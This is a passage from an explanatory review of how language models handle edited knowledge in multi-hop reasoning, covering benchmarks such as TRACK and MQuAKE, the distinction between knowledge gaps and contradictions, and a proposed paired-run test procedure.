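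A chain can have only one direct failure but several propagated errors. If a model picks the wrong entity at the first of four hops, it never reaches the other three facts, so one mistake counts as four failures. The figures therefore depend on how early chains break as well as how often. Direct failures also occurred on facts the model already knew, where there was no conflict.

Using every fact didn't guarantee a correct answer either, especially in programming. With its missing facts supplied, o4-mini used all the required functions correctly in 77.0% of programming cases, but only 40.6% of cases had both correct function use and a working program. The failures that occurred despite correct function use are reasoning errors, which better editing wouldn't prevent.

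### Gaps and contradictions

TRACK describes every unknown fact as a source of conflict, but many may be gaps in the model's knowledge. If the model doesn't know who is mayor of a small city, for example, it has no belief that conflicts with the supplied name. The probing prompt can't separate gaps from conflicts, because it includes an instruction to guess and always return an entity. TRACK's measure of confidence can't separate them either, because it counts only correct answers. A model with a firm outdated belief that answers "Rishi Sunak" ten times out of ten scores zero, as does a model with no firm belief that gives ten different wrong names.

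The ten answers would allow a better measure. If $n_a$ is the number of times the model gives answer $a$, and $a^*$ is the correct answer, then

$$B = \max_{a \neq a^*} \frac{n_a}{10}$$

is the strength of its most common wrong belief. In the example, $B$ is 1.0 for the first model and 0.1 for the second. Sorting the unknown facts by $B$ would show whether models really do use contradicted facts less often than new ones. Feng and colleagues did repeat their analysis without the questions whose facts the model already knew, and their conclusions held, but the remaining questions still mix gaps with contradictions.

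Yamin and colleagues compared new and contradictory information more directly in their questions about cause and effect. Without extra training, accuracy was between 60% and 75% when a premise added new information and about 50% when it contradicted what the models knew. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 90% with new information but barely changed it with contradictory information. Even the new information could conflict slightly with what a model believed. One premise was that excessive rain causes a boy called Timmy to eat vegetables, and a model probably has a weak prior belief that it doesn't. Contradiction therefore seems to make a task harder, and TRACK's results may understate the problem because so many of its facts are missing from the model's knowledge rather than in conflict with it.

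### Counterfactual edits and genuine updates

TRACK's facts are also true, and a model may be less likely to reject a real update than a false claim about a country's capital. In-context methods do score higher on real updates. In tests of CAPE-KG that used Llama 2 7B and applied one case's edits at a time, PokeMQA's score rose from 44.1% on counterfactual edits to 75.4% on real updates. MeLLo's rose from 33.6% to 65.8%, and CAPE-KG's from 78.0% to 93.4%.

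The two sets differ in more than plausibility, though. Every real-update case has one edit, and 76% have two hops. The counterfactual cases average two edits, and two-thirds have three or four hops. If a method handles each edit correctly 75.4% of the time, independently, it gets two right in $0.754^2 \approx 57\%$ of cases. This drop alone would account for more than half of PokeMQA's gap. Some models may also have learned the real updates in training.

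*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* removes that last advantage by giving the new office-holders in its realistic updates invented names. The results below are for facts trained into the weights of Qwen3-32B, which answered multi-hop questions without reasoning first. The middle column covers only questions that need two or three of the new facts.

| Method | Realistic updates (%) | Realistic, two or three new facts (%) | Counterfactual edits (%) |
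|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.0 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 4.3 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5 | 36.5 | 23.7 |
| Training on single-hop questions | 88.7 | 62.5 | 36.0 |

Realistic updates were far easier for the two methods that train on questions, but not for ROME and AlphaEdit. For ordinary fine-tuning, the 63-point gap between the first and last columns shrinks to 13 points when the realistic questions also need several new facts. The number of edits therefore seems to matter more than their plausibility.

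Implausible statements don't always provoke doubt, either. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) altered medical evidence to support nonsense words or non-medical items as treatments, then checked the models' reasoning for signs that they had noticed the problem. With the altered evidence in the prompt, most reasoning either showed no such sign or reinterpreted the odd treatment to make more sense. Models noticed non-medical treatments most often. A model trained to reason noticed nonsense words only slightly more often than its ordinary counterpart, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. In a separate comparison, reasoning training made a model rely more on the evidence. The questions didn't require a chain of facts, so these results don't rule out doubt that develops later.

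Evidence on the newest models is thin. TRACK's newest reasoning model dates from 2025, and work from 2026 on newer models mostly concerns single facts. One example is the test of GPT-5.5 with outdated medical documents, where the danger was that the model doubted the documents too little. *EngramEdit* (October 2026), which changes stored embeddings for short word sequences, reports that its advantage over other editing methods holds on MQuAKE cases of up to four hops, but it doesn't compare genuine with counterfactual edits.

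A matched comparison is missing. For the same subject and relation, such as the British head of government, a researcher could supply the genuine successor, an invented but ordinary name, and an absurd choice such as a footballer who died in 1950. The model must have finished training before the real successor took office, and the number of hops should stay the same. Any difference in the model's doubt would then come from the plausibility of the names.

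### A test procedure

The procedure below draws on the methods and faults described so far, but no study covered here has run all of it. It applies to in-context editing and uses one edit per question, so that if an edit causes a failure, it is clear which one. The example uses the first edit in the *American Ninja Warrior* chain and leaves the British capital as London.

**1. Check the model's internal knowledge.** The tester asks a separate question about each hop on the original and edited paths, ten times each, without supplying any facts and with "I don't know" allowed as an answer. In this example, the questions cover the show's country of origin and the capitals of both countries. A multi-hop question enters the main test only if the model reliably gives the original object for the edited hop and the correct answer for every other hop on both paths. Questions for which the model doesn't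 reliably give any one object for the edited hop serve as a control.

**2. The tester runs the same question four times.** Only one line of the prompt changes between runs, and that line's position and the instructions around it stay the same.

| Run | Line supplied | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact | American Ninja Warrior was created in the United States of America. | Washington, D.C. |
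| Edited fact | American Ninja Warrior was created in the United Kingdom. | London |
| Atomic question | Which country was American Ninja Warrior created in? | Washington, D.C. |
| Masked fact | American Ninja Warrior was created in ___. | Washington, D.C. |

The last two lines don't contain the new object, so the model should fill it in from parametric knowledge. Scoring those runs against "London" would make them look like failures.

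**3. Pairwise comparisons.** Each pair of runs is meant to differ in only one way, as with IRAKE's hints. Comparing the original fact with the edited one isolates the effect of conflict, comparing the original with the masked fact isolates the effect of showing the object, and comparing the masked fact with the atomic question isolates the effect of form.

Suppose a model answers 184 of 200 questions correctly with the original fact, 156 with the edited fact, and 182 with either of the other lines. Conflict is the likely cause of most of the 28-question drop. If the model also scored 156 with the masked line, the original fact would be helping by revealing the answer, and the test couldn't show whether the edited fact did harm or merely failed to help.

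Because the questions are the same in both runs, the right test looks only at those where the results differ. If 36 questions succeed only with the original fact and 8 only with the edited one, McNemar's test for paired results gives

$$z = \frac{36 - 8}{\sqrt{36 + 8}} \approx 4.2,$$

far beyond the 1.96 that would be surprising by chance.

The fourth step is to repeat the test on the gaps, where the model has no firm belief. Neither the original nor the edited fact contradicts a belief there, so the model should reason about equally well with either. If it reasons just as badly with the edited fact as it does where it has a firm belief, the cause is something other than conflict, such as a less familiar reasoning path.

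**5. The test should score the reasoning steps as well as the final answer.** It should record the final answer for each wording separately, every intermediate answer, whether the model kept to its plan, and whether doubt came before or after the edited fact. It should also count responses that hit the length limit or contain no readable answer, and report them separately. If the model supports extended thinking, the test should include all four runs with and without it, and the judge should receive the full text in both cases.

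The judge may mark an edited answer wrong because it is false in the real world. To prevent this, the judging prompt in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) tells the judge to treat the reference answers as authoritative and not to correct them from real-world knowledge. It also tells the judge to fail a response that offers several answers without settling on one. A response that answers "London" and adds a note about the show's true origin should still pass.

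**6. The memory comes last.** Steps 2 to 5 give the model the right line every time, so they don't test retrieval. This step puts the edits in a shared memory, with conflicting ones masked, and runs the full method. Any further drop in accuracy then comes from failed retrieval or from irrelevant facts in the prompt. The test also needs questions that no edit should affect, because a method that applies edits too freely can do well on the rest.

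*Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) does part of this. It tests a system on multi-hop questions with the original facts, then replaces 100 or 356 of the questions with counterfactual versions that don't conflict with one another, and updates the knowledge store to match. The system stayed well ahead of Search-R1, a rival that searches text. But each edited set also contains unchanged questions, so the average understates the effect of conflict. Comparing scores on only the replaced questions with scores on their originals would show that effect much more clearly.

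Weight editing needs a different baseline because there is no line in the prompt to swap. The nearest equivalent is to ask the unedited and edited models the same questions and score the edited hop, the unedited hop and the full question separately, as *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* does. Training the original fact into a second copy of the model by the same method would help separate errors caused by conflicting knowledge from errors caused by damage to the model. If that copy also reasons badly, the editing procedure itself is causing the problem.
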